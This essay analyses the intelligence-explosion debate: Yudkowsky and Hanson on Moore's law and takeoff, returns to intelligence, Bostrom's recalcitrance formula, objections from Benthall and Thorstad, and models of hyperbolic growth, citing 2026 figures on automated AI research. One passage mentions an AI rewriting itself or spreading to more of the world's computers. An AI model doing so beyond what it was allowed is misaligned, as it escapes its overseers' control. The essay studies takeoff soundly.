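Yudkowsky wondered in 2008 which method had the better record when the two clashed, but could not think of a historical case. His 2013 paper describes one, though for another purpose. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a control rod out of the first nuclear reactor in six-inch steps. After each step, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Before a final twelve-inch pull, Fermi announced that this time the number would not level off. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. Someone extending the earlier readings would have expected another plateau.

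Fermi could make that prediction because he understood neutrons and uranium well enough to calculate what they would do. Yudkowsky says that nobody understands intelligence that well, so he cannot say when progress will speed up or by how much. In 2008 he said his view was strong enough to support the claim "Things should speed up here", but not the claim that the doubling time will halve.

### From using Moore's law to dropping it

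Yudkowsky once made this kind of forecast himself. In the 1990s he talked about when Moore's law would lead to hardware equal to the human brain. At seventeen, he asked what would happen to the 18-month doubling time once computers were doing the research.

In a mailing-list reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) was already calling that scenario an illustration and saying it was not plausible as a forecast. He wrote that nothing justified extending the 18 months indefinitely or assuming that AIs would have the same abilities as human researchers. Yet he made a far bolder forecast in the same post. Given computing power equal to a human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He has since disowned his work from this period, and his website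 describes everything he produced in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete".

Yudkowsky stopped predicting AI's arrival date from hardware trends when he realised that the computing power needed depends on how well the designers understand intelligence. A program that does not copy the brain need not match its computing power. He felt "betrayed", decided that this kind of forecasting was a corruption of futurism, and made only qualitative predictions from then on.

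By 2013 Yudkowsky had another reason for setting the curves aside, which would apply even if Moore's law held forever. An AI improving itself could rewrite its own program or spread to more of the world's existing computers. Either would improve it much sooner than a new chip factory, which would take years to build. So the hardware curve might be of little use for predicting takeoff.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also concentrates on software, because developers can use an improved system for research almost immediately, while new hardware takes years. But it treats hardware as a more serious limit than Yudkowsky did. If the experiments needed to improve AI grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the paper's limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Yudkowsky had expected AI to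 depend mostly on algorithms rather than on large amounts of hardware, and he later acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster than the view he defended against Hanson had implied.

Others who expect an intelligence explosion also avoid relying on the curves. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked with Yudkowsky at the institute now called MIRI, list what they do not assume in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012):

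- that Moore's law will continue
- that hardware determines progress in software
- that faster computers necessarily mean faster thought
- that technology follows exponential rather than S-shaped curves
- that progress in AI is speeding up rather than slowing down

They argue instead that several different routes lead to an intelligence explosion, so it doesn't depend on any one trend. They still estimate a substantial chance that human-level AI will arrive before 2100. They also don't rely on the assumption behind Yudkowsky's million-times-faster minds, so their version of the argument holds even if that example fails.

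### Chips that computers already helped to design

Readers of the 2008 debate objected that computers had been helping to design chips for decades. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, argued that Moore's law was already a process of self-improvement, in which each generation of machines sped up work on the next. Another reader noted that the pace had still stayed the same. Each generation needed more machine intelligence than the last just to keep the doubling time from growing.

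Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, answered that faster chips would speed up Intel's engineers far more if the engineers ran on them than if they only used them. He guessed that the doubling time would rise from 18 months to perhaps 19 if the engineers had to use computers from 1998, and fall to perhaps 17 if someone gave them sealed computers from 2018, because their computers were not what held them back. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, chips 64 times faster would make them work 64 times faster.

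One reader replied that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a 1998 machine. Yudkowsky thought Intel would link many old machines together, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new manufacturing methods might be an obstacle. He did not work at Intel and invited correction from anyone who did. Hanson objected more generally that a loop of causes that strengthen one another need not accelerate, and that Yudkowsky's model left out items found in even the simplest standard growth models.

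The distinction between using computers and being replaced by them has held up well. Chan and colleagues also draw it, and they see AI as new because of how much of the research it takes over. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore treats some version of the self-improvement loop as already operating.

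But in Yudkowsky's example, the researchers all start running on the chips at once. In reality the change is gradual, and people still direct most of the work. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI will speed up its own development slightly, then modestly, before it can do so dramatically. If that is right, progress should depart from the old curve slowly at first, and people watching closely might get some warning. The warning might be short, given how far the share moved in five months.

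### Problems that get harder as minds improve

Kurzweil's improvised reply, that difficulty might rise as fast as ability, deserves more attention than either man gave it. Yudkowsky's main answer is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just as AIs began improving them. He adds that if difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent any acceleration, it should also have kept human engineers from making exponential progress.

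The history of the chip industry weakens this answer. Human engineers made exponential progress, but their companies spent exponentially more on research to sustain it. The problems were therefore getting harder all along, and they could keep absorbing extra effort without a sudden jump in difficulty. Yudkowsky knew this, and noted that the computing power of Intel's chips had grown faster than the company's research costs. The argument depends on how those two rates compare, which cannot be determined from the shape of Moore's law alone.

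Computer chess is another popular example. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, charted the ratings of chess programs over more than 30 years and found an almost straight line, even though computing power and the efficiency of the programs had both grown exponentially. This looks like strongly diminishing returns when progress is measured in rating points. A player rated 100 points above another should win 64 per cent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. A lead of 400 points gives odds of about 10 to 1, and 800 points gives 100 to 1, so steady growth in points is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether the chart shows diminishing returns to intelligence therefore depends on which measure matters for research.

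The best evidence for AI itself comes from estimates of the returns ratio, r, which compares how strongly research effort raises progress with how fast ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r is above one, fully automated research would accelerate. The estimates rest on little data, but they are evidence against the idea that rising difficulty exactly offsets the gains from faster researchers. Even if r were below one, a sudden increase in researchers' speed would bring a burst of progress before the difficulty caught up, which would be enough to make progress depart from the extrapolated curve.

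### The record of those who trusted the graph

One reader defended Moore's law on its record. He wrote that people who had planned for progress faster or slower than the graph had done badly, citing Star Bridge, which built "hypercomputers", and Ted Nelson's hypertext project Xanadu. People who followed the graph, he wrote, had done well. He did not expect Moore's law to last forever, but he saw no future point at which another method would become more reliable. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how to take the disagreement further.

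The curves have a real forecasting record, and hindcasts since 2013 have made it much more solid. But that record doesn't bear directly on AI takeoff, because it comes entirely from a world in which human engineers competed with one another. Successful forecasts made under those conditions, however many, cannot show that the curves would hold under different ones.

They do give a reason to distrust departures from the graph. Someone who departs from it relies on a private model of causes, and such models have often misled confident and knowledgeable people. Yudkowsky's own 1998 prediction shows that confidence. It depended on a Manhattan Project that he never got, so it was never tested, but he now thinks the reasoning behind it was wrong. He restricts himself to lopsided cases to guard against such mistakes, but this works only if he can recognise a lopsided case, which he admits is hard.

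### Predictions without dates

Readers also complained that a prediction without a date is very hard to refute. If someone predicts that AI will improve itself explosively and nothing happens by 2060, the prediction could still come true later. Yudkowsky called this an obvious problem but asked whether he should pretend to know a date when he did not. Another reader argued that people who expect self-improving AI next year should behave very differently from people who expect it in 2100, so anyone who considers it a matter of life and death has to act on some estimate of when it will arrive.

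*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (Yudkowsky, 2008) contains his fullest defence. An antiprediction, in his usage, is a claim that sounds bold only because people pay too much attention to one narrow possibility. "You won't win the lottery" is an example. He applied the idea to takeoff by considering every possible number of computing steps, from very few to astronomically many. Ordinary human timescales cover only a small part of that range, so he concluded that explosive self-improvement by an AI would probably take less than a week or more than a century.

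Yudkowsky called this version of the argument "pretty naive", and it is, because it treats the pace as if it could fall anywhere in an enormous range, although people know a good deal about what sets it. Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can take three months or more. Today's partly automated research moves on a scale of months, which is within the range he considered unlikely. This does not refute him, since no explosion has occurred, but it shows how much relevant knowledge can be left out of an antiprediction.

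Commenters also accused Yudkowsky of arguing that a sudden takeoff is possible and then writing as though he had shown it to be inevitable. Another commenter predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI without attention to its safety and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky offered a bet with no deadline, in which he would take $10 immediately and pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. The commenter accepted and sent the $10.

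Yudkowsky makes the same kind of claim about Moore's law. He says that progress will speed up if machines replace human researchers, but he does not say when that will happen. He would be wrong if machines took over the research and progress continued at its old pace.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a recent version of the complaint. It describes the intelligence explosion as an idea that has gone sixty years without empirical support, and reports that measurements of AI training show no acceleration of the kind self-improvement would cause. But people did the research for nearly all of those sixty years, so Yudkowsky's argument implied that there would be no explosion. AI began doing the research on a significant scale only in 2026. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that the newest systems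 are probably getting close.

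## Reasoning from first principles about returns to intelligence

Instead of basing a forecast on the curves, Yudkowsky starts by asking about returns, or how much further improvement results when an AI system gets better at designing AI. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computers and described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

### Good's argument and the step it lacks

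Good's argument takes up a single paragraph, which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes in full. It can be set out in five steps.

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on.
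5. Human intelligence is left far behind.

I. J. Good's argument doesn't establish how large each improvement would be, though he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine adds 10 points on some scale of ability, its successor adds 5, and the next adds 2.5, with each later gain half the one before. Every machine is better than its predecessor, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

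Good assumed more than his argument needs. Yudkowsky points out that a machine could start an intelligence explosion by being brilliant at designing AI, even if it were poor at, say, persuading people. It might not even have to match human designers, since natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise, the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent again, and after n generations intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1^n. A thousandfold gain takes about 73 generations, which is 73 years if each generation takes a year and about six years if each takes a month. The thesis therefore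 can't be used to predict dates without an estimate of how long each generation takes.

Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He argued that their design abilities differed fairly little, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that this is far too little evidence. It is one case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. The comparison also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was yet unable to design a computer. These objections seem right, so although the proportionality thesis states clearly what Good's argument needs, the Turing example does little to show that it is true.

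### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky frames the same question with an analogy to nuclear physics. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below one, every chain dies out, after an average of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting the first. That is ten neutrons if k is 0.9 and a hundred if k is 0.99. If k is above one, the number of neutrons keeps growing until something stops it.

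Fermi's 1942 reactor, whose neutron count doubled every two minutes, had a k of 1.0006, compared with around 2.3 in a bomb. About 0.6 per cent of the reactor's neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fragments left by earlier fissions. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons, which appear at once, had given a k of 1.0006 by themselves, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

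Growth therefore depends on generation time as well as on k. In this comparison, software rewrites correspond to prompt neutrons and new chip factories to delayed ones. Yudkowsky uses the reactor as a simple example to aid reasoning, without claiming that AI will behave like uranium.

He then describes three cases.

If k is below one, self-improvement levels off. The usual argument for this case is that most hard problems require exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance, so an AI that does an amount of work w gets a return of only log(w). With w = 1,000, the first return is 6.908, and adding it to the work raises the next return only to 6.915, where it stays. If this is right, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish little more than one, and Moore's law would end partly because faster chips would not be worth buying.

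If k is slightly above one, the result is steady combustion. The world economy already works like this, with people reinvesting what they produce and output growing roughly exponentially. In this scenario, AI systems take over a growing share of the work and growth speeds up gradually, perhaps until output doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. No single system matters much compared with the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed the description.

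If k is well above one and generations are short, there is an explosion. People have never been able to use science to give themselves larger or faster brains, but an AI could do the equivalent. Yudkowsky expects an explosion, for reasons he draws from a handful of historical records. He treats all of these records as facts that a correct theory of returns has to fit, because picking one as the model for AI would be another round of reference class tennis.

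### The evidence from human evolution

The most important record is that of human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. Natural selection worked the same way throughout. If each step up in intelligence had been ten times harder than the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. Yudkowsky infers that intelligence did not become sharply harder to improve as it rose.

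He draws a second inference from brain size. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so the improvement in intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation had allowed the same thinking for 19 per cent, and further thinking had been worth little, selection would have kept the energy saving and brains would have shrunk. They grew instead, which suggests that better-organised brains made extra brain tissue more valuable.

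Several points weaken this argument. Fossil species are arbitrary markers, and nobody can measure how much intelligence separates them. Yudkowsky admits that his appeal to throat shapes, tools and campfires is not rigorous. Selection for intelligence also probably intensified once early humans competed mainly by outwitting one another, in which case the shorter interval may contain more selection than the longer one.

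His answer to the point about selection is mathematical. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about

2 × ln(N) / s

generations to do it, where N is the size of the population. For an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 100,000, that is a 6 per cent chance and 768 generations. Cut the advantage to a hundredth of that and the chance falls to 0.06 per cent, while the wait rises to about 77,000 generations. Had improvements to the brain brought smaller and smaller benefits, its evolution would have nearly stopped. But the formula concerns fitness, and intelligence can translate into fitness oddly. If people preferred mates who were even slightly cleverer, a tiny gain in ability could have brought many more children, and Yudkowsky allows for this.

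Intelligence may also almost never evolve, and the path to it may look easy only because we live on one of the rare planets where it did. A result that goes back to Hanson partly answers this objection. On such a planet, the very improbable steps should be spread fairly evenly over its whole history, however improbable each one was. The step from apes to humans took only a few million years, which is too short for it to be one of them.

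Language is a harder problem for the argument. It lets humans pool what they learn, which chimpanzees hardly do. Much of the gap between the two species may come from crossing that threshold, which can happen only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed it, since they cannot copy a skill from one brain to another as AI systems might. He concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims of this kind. The fossils are decent evidence against the view that intelligence always requires exponentially more hardware, but they provide no evidence about returns above the human level, because nothing more intelligent than humans has evolved.

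### Chess, hardware and software

Chess programs' ratings have risen in a nearly straight line, which looks at first like evidence for a fizzle. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where performance improved linearly as computing power grew exponentially. If intelligence behaves like this, he argues, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

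Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from chess. Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary desktop processor running at 2.4 billion. With a fifth of the computing power, it was about 500 points stronger, which implies odds of roughly 18 to 1 in its favour. Better software had produced a gain that would have been very expensive to get from more hardware, even though far fewer people worked on chess programs than on chips.

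Both observations can be true, since returns to hardware alone were poor and returns to software were good. But neither is enough to determine k for AI research. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a straight line may represent exponential growth in the odds of winning. The rules of chess also never change, and a programmer can test an idea overnight by having two programs play each other, whereas in much of science researchers have to wait for experiments.

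### Engineers against natural selection

A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day, far less time than a single useful mutation takes to spread. Engineers can also reach designs that evolution almost never finds. Freely rotating wheels work very well but are nearly absent from living things, because half a wheel is no use to an animal.

Yudkowsky concludes that anything natural selection could do should be easier for engineers. Selection hit no barrier between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, so he would not expect engineers to hit one. He would be astonished if they took eighty years to build an AI with the intelligence of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach the human level. An AI that designs AI should do better still because it can use each improvement to make the next, whereas evolution never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to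 choose mutations.

However, evolution had an enormous head start. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that it went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before producing humans. Engineers still haven't built a machine that fully reproduces itself, as simple cells were doing billions of years ago. Yudkowsky also grants that the difficulty curves for evolution and for engineers need not have the same shape, but he thinks they are unlikely to differ in just the way that would stall engineers near the human level.

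Another weakness is that he pictured AI progressing from the level of a lizard to that of a mouse, a chimpanzee and then a human. Developers have since built systems that solve famous problems in mathematics before building any that could handle objects as deftly as a chimpanzee. Because AI skipped several of these stages, their spacing in evolution is a poor guide to its progress.

### More minds, faster minds and better minds

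Returns may also depend on what an AI system buys with its gains. Yudkowsky's informal ranking is

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

In words, running more minds helps less than running larger or faster ones, and those help less than improving how a mind works.

He ranks speed above quantity because much work has to happen in sequence. Nobody can invent the jet aircraft and the engine technology it depends on at the same moment. A fast processor can always do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse is not always possible. He ranks size above quantity because parts of one brain exchange far more information than separate people can through speech. Four times as much brain should therefore help a researcher more than three extra colleagues. He ranks quality first because no number of chimpanzees could replace one human scientist.

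Yudkowsky's liveliest example is a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov played against the rest of the world over the internet. More than fifty thousand people took part, with about five thousand voting on a typical move and several young masters advising them. They played far better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added a correction saying that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' discussion forum during the game, which weakens the example a good deal.

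The ranking was central to Yudkowsky's quarrel with Hanson, whose model economy consists of "ems" (software copies of scanned human brains) and grows by running more of them. Yudkowsky thought the model left out everything interesting and made the forecast predictably too low. Hanson replied that every formal model leaves out something important, so omitting a factor does not mean the modeller thinks it negligible.

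The growth of science gives the ranking some support. The number of papers published worldwide doubles about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspects that scientific institutions make poor use of the people they add, a problem that a single AI spread over more hardware would not have. He also considers a more charitable explanation, that the problems have been getting harder. If so, AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, however well organised they were. He says that size is the kind of investment he knows least about and that the sociology of science is not his field.

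### Bostrom's formula and Benthall's objection

Bostrom turned the argument into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If I is a system's intelligence,

dI/dt = O / R

The left side is the rate at which intelligence (I) improves. O is optimisation power, the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. An AI that works on itself adds to O as it becomes more intelligent, so the course of its growth depends on how R changes. The table assumes that O is proportional to I. In each case, I starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 per cent a month.

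| Resistance, R | Rate of improvement per month | I after 5 months | I after 9 months | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | Linear |
| Stays constant | 0.1 × I | 1.65 | 2.5 | Exponential |
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | 0.1 × I² | 2 | 10 | Hyperbolic, infinite at 10 months |

Bostrom's most dramatic example uses falling resistance. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold shortly before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. Those figures follow if outside researchers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system then starts adding effort of its own, equal to theirs at first. The solution is

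I = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

where t is in months. The denominator reaches zero at t = 18.

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that Bostrom neglects the top row of the table. A system may find the easy improvements first and then have to search harder and harder for the rest. If resistance rises in a straight line with intelligence, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (a × I + b) / (c × I + d)

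where a, b, c and d are positive constants. As I grows, b and d stop mattering and the rate settles at a/c. Intelligence keeps rising, but at a steady pace, with no explosion.

Benthall also argues that resistance does rise, at least for prediction, which he considers part of any kind of intelligence. A system that learns from data in the ideal statistical way can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately until the calculation is perfect, and it can calculate faster up to the limit of its hardware. It can't usefully revise the assumptions it held before seeing any data, because it would have nothing to base the revision on. Further improvement requires better data or more hardware, and both depend on the outside world.

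The point Benthall draws from the equation is fair, though he says it is not decisive. His argument from the limits of prediction is less persuasive. Such a limit would prevent an intelligence explosion only if it were close to human ability, and he gives no reason to think that perfect inference from the data people already have would be only slightly better than what people manage. An AI system also would not have to improve in isolation, since developers connect their systems to large data centres and to much of what humanity has written.

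### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants that AI may reach something like human intelligence, but he doubts that a long period of accelerating growth will follow and produce machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this an extraordinary claim that starts with a low probability, so its defenders need excellent evidence.

His strongest general reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The research effort behind each doubling in Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that better researchers would not escape this, because the easy ideas run out no matter who is looking for them.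 He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, such as a slow component in an algorithm or the time needed to mine materials and build factories, and that every growth process eventually reaches physical limits.

He also finds little support for low resistance in Bostrom's book. Some of Bostrom's scenarios are plausible but modest, such as training a system on the entire Library of Congress. Others, such as a single clever insight that yields superintelligence, restate the hope without evidence. Bostrom relied on Moore's law to argue that resistance falls. He supposed that computer capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that resistance fell as capacity rose.

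Thorstad answers, correctly, that the effort was not constant, but this weakens the argument less than it seems to. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they grew about three-million-fold. Effort rose only eighteenfold, so resistance, measured in effort per added transistor, would still be more than 100,000 times lower at the end than at the start.

Thorstad's case therefore rests on a different objection, that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, the same history shows resistance rising eighteenfold. The two scales give opposite answers, and nobody has established which one matters for designing AI. Thorstad thinks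 it is up to the defenders of an intelligence explosion to do so, and Bostrom's formula cannot be tested until somebody does.

Thorstad and Yudkowsky also start from different defaults. Thorstad would find sustained acceleration surprising, while Yudkowsky would be surprised if the difficulty curve turned sharply upward just above human intelligence, which is an arbitrary place for it to turn. Each has a point, partly because they are arguing about different amounts of progress. Thorstad says that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, but that they matter when small losses compound over many rounds. Someone could accept everything he says about growth over several orders of magnitude and still expect AI to move well past human researchers in a short burst.

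### Sixty years without an explosion

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, the 2025 paper that contains the complaint about sixty years without empirical support, also reports that experiments in self-improvement produce small gains for one or two cycles and then level off, and that human researchers conceived every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. According to the paper, yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

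The test scores are weak evidence because they cannot exceed 100 per cent. As systems approach that maximum, their yearly gains have to shrink, however quickly they are improving at anything else.

The levelling off does not help decide between the two views, because Yudkowsky expected it. In 2013 he wrote that a self-improving system would either get stuck without outside help, "like all current AIs", or break through, with only a narrow range of cases in between. The chain reaction in a nuclear reactor just below the critical point also levels off every time. Because no intelligence explosion had yet occurred, he reasoned that the next new system had much less than an even chance of starting one, but that the chance of some system doing so over the following decades was much higher.

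This answers the complaint, but a theory that predicts plateaus until they stop is hard to test in advance. The reactor analogy suggests one test. As k approaches one from below, neutron chains run longer before they die out. If AI is approaching the same threshold, successive systems should get further on their own before they stall, which researchers could measure. The 2025 paper reports plateaus, but not whether they come later in newer systems.

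### Scoring the debate of 2008

Yudkowsky's first-principles reasoning has one partial track record, from the side predictions he and Hanson made about AI development during their debate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviewed the debate's texts from 2008 to 2013 to see whose predictions had held up, using evidence up to about the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in 2023. ("FOOM" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, local explosion.)

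| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Judged closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before emulated brains? | Yes | Probably not, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one system help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
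| What matters more for progress, algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms, by far | Computing power, along with accumulated knowledge | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Not much | Very much | Unclear |

The overall verdict was that "Hanson probably does a little better". Some readers disagreed with particular rows. One thought that two language models still cannot pass knowledge to each other directly. Another thought that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view implied. The second reader gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on when AI would come and how general its designs would be, and Hanson a clear advantage on the importance of computing power and heavy investment. With so few questions, the total depends on how much weight each one gets.

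The row on computing power bears most directly on returns to intelligence. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition program, started the boom in deep learning largely because its creators ran it on graphics processors, which let them train a much larger network. Over the next eight years the computing power used in training doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky had based his expectation partly on human evolution and the modest growth of the human brain, the same evidence he uses to argue that k is large. That evidence led him to a wrong expectation about hardware, which is a reason to trust it less on returns. Hanson had relied on ordinary economics, as his rule about tested concepts requires.

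Yudkowsky has since attributed the heavy use of computing power to researchers' limits rather than to a basic fact about computer science. That could be true, in which case a more capable AI researcher might find far more efficient methods and Yudkowsky's ranking would still hold. But his explanation would fit almost any amount of computing power that developers turned out to need.

Yudkowsky admits that deep learning advanced faster than he expected when he debated Hanson. In 2021 he concluded that events can be more extreme than the part of his theory he is sure of, which is only that an AI well above von Neumann's level would improve itself explosively. Since he had expected too little progress, too late, his error is no reason to expect slow progress. But those gains came from human researchers training larger networks on more data, so they are weak evidence of how far an AI system could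 improve itself.

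## What happens to the curve when machines do the research

Nobody has measured the returns to intelligence above the human level, but people have worked out what different assumptions about those returns imply. The simplest models keep Moore's law as it was, except that machines design the chips instead of people.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

Suppose that the chip designers are programs running on the chips they design, and that computing speed doubles after every 18 months of their working time. By the calendar, the first doubling takes 18 months. The designers now think twice as fast, so they get through the next 18 months of work in nine, and the 18 months after that in four and a half. Altogether this takes

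18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + ... = 18 / (1 − 1/2) = 36 months

Every further doubling happens within 36 months of the start, and at 36 months the formula predicts infinitely fast computers. The tenth doubling takes about a day and the twentieth about 90 seconds.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an argument of this kind in 1985, in which the first doubling takes two years and the curve reaches infinity after four. The philosopher Toby Ord retells it in a study of these models, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Yudkowsky used the 18-month version in 2008, though he found it uninteresting as a forecast because the researchers in it get faster but not smarter.

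*Sustained Strong Recursion* also states the argument as an equation. Let y be the time the researchers have experienced and s the speed of their computers. If Moore's law is exponential in the researchers' own time, then s = e^y in suitable units. Researchers running at speed s experience s years in each calendar year, so dy/dt = s. Putting the two together gives

dy/dt = e^y

To solve it, rewrite it as e^(−y) dy = dt and integrate both sides, which gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where C is a constant set by the starting point. Therefore

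y = −ln(C − t) and s = 1 / (C − t)

As t approaches C, the denominator approaches zero and the speed grows without limit. This is the same kind of hyperbola as the 1960 population curve, because in both the growth rate is proportional to the quantity that is growing.

With a doubling for every 18 months of researchers' time, the equation reaches infinity after 18 / ln 2 months, or about 26, compared with 36 in the step-by-step version. In the equation, researchers benefit from each small improvement at once, whereas in the step-by-step version they wait for a full doubling before moving to new chips. The ten-month difference comes entirely from how often they upgrade.

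### What a slow step does

Yudkowsky also considered a ten-year stretch in which chips do not improve until somebody makes a hard-won breakthrough. The ten years are measured in the researchers' subjective time, so the stretch's calendar length depends on when it comes. If chips have doubled six times, the researchers think 64 times as fast and get through it in less than two months. If chips have doubled only once, it takes five years, which is longer than all the doublings combined.

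A permanent limit would stop the feedback loop in which machines do the research. Yudkowsky told a commenter that the loop could stay stuck for a billion years if research had stopped producing anything. He also pointed out that feeding research back into itself can slow growth. If progress rises only with the logarithm of research time, the loop runs more slowly than the original process did.

His example assumes that robots, sensors and factories speed up along with the researchers. The right-hand columns of the table show the results without that assumption. Physical work takes up six of the first 18 months and always takes six months, so only the other twelve months shrink.

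| Doubling | All work speeds up: months taken | Total months | Six months stay fixed: months taken | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2nd | 9 | 27 | 12 | 30 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 31.5 | 9 | 39 |
| 4th | 2.3 | 33.8 | 7.5 | 46.5 |
| 5th | 1.1 | 34.9 | 6.8 | 53.3 |
| 10th | 0.04 | 35.96 | 6.02 | 84 |

With the fixed six months, computing speed never reaches infinity. It settles into ordinary exponential growth at three times the old pace.

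Real chip making has longer delays than this. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, 2025) estimate that bringing a new chip technology into existing factories and building up a stock of chips takes many months. Because of such delays, most recent models of an intelligence explosion hold hardware fixed and consider only software.

### How fast each round has to shrink

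The roboticist Hans Moravec showed in 1999 and 2003 that the argument does not need Moore's law to be exponential. If nth-generation machines are only n times as fast as the first, and the first round of research takes two years, the next takes one year, then two thirds of a year, then half a year. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, reaching about 29 years after a million rounds. If the nth generation is instead n² times as fast, infinitely many rounds fit into about 3.3 years. Moravec located the boundary between unlimited and finite total time just above n × log n × log log n, with further logarithms continuing the pattern.

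Kurzweil preferred a milder equation, in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge that Ord found after deriving the same one himself:

dA/dt = k × A × log A

A stands for the level of technology and k is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to log A, so A has to be squared before the growth rate doubles. Starting from 100, the growth rate doubles when A reaches 10,000 and doubles again at 100 million. In Yudkowsky's model, by comparison, the growth rate doubles whenever computing speed does. The solution to Kurzweil's equation is the kind of double exponential he had already seen in the history of computing:

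A = A0^(e^(kt))

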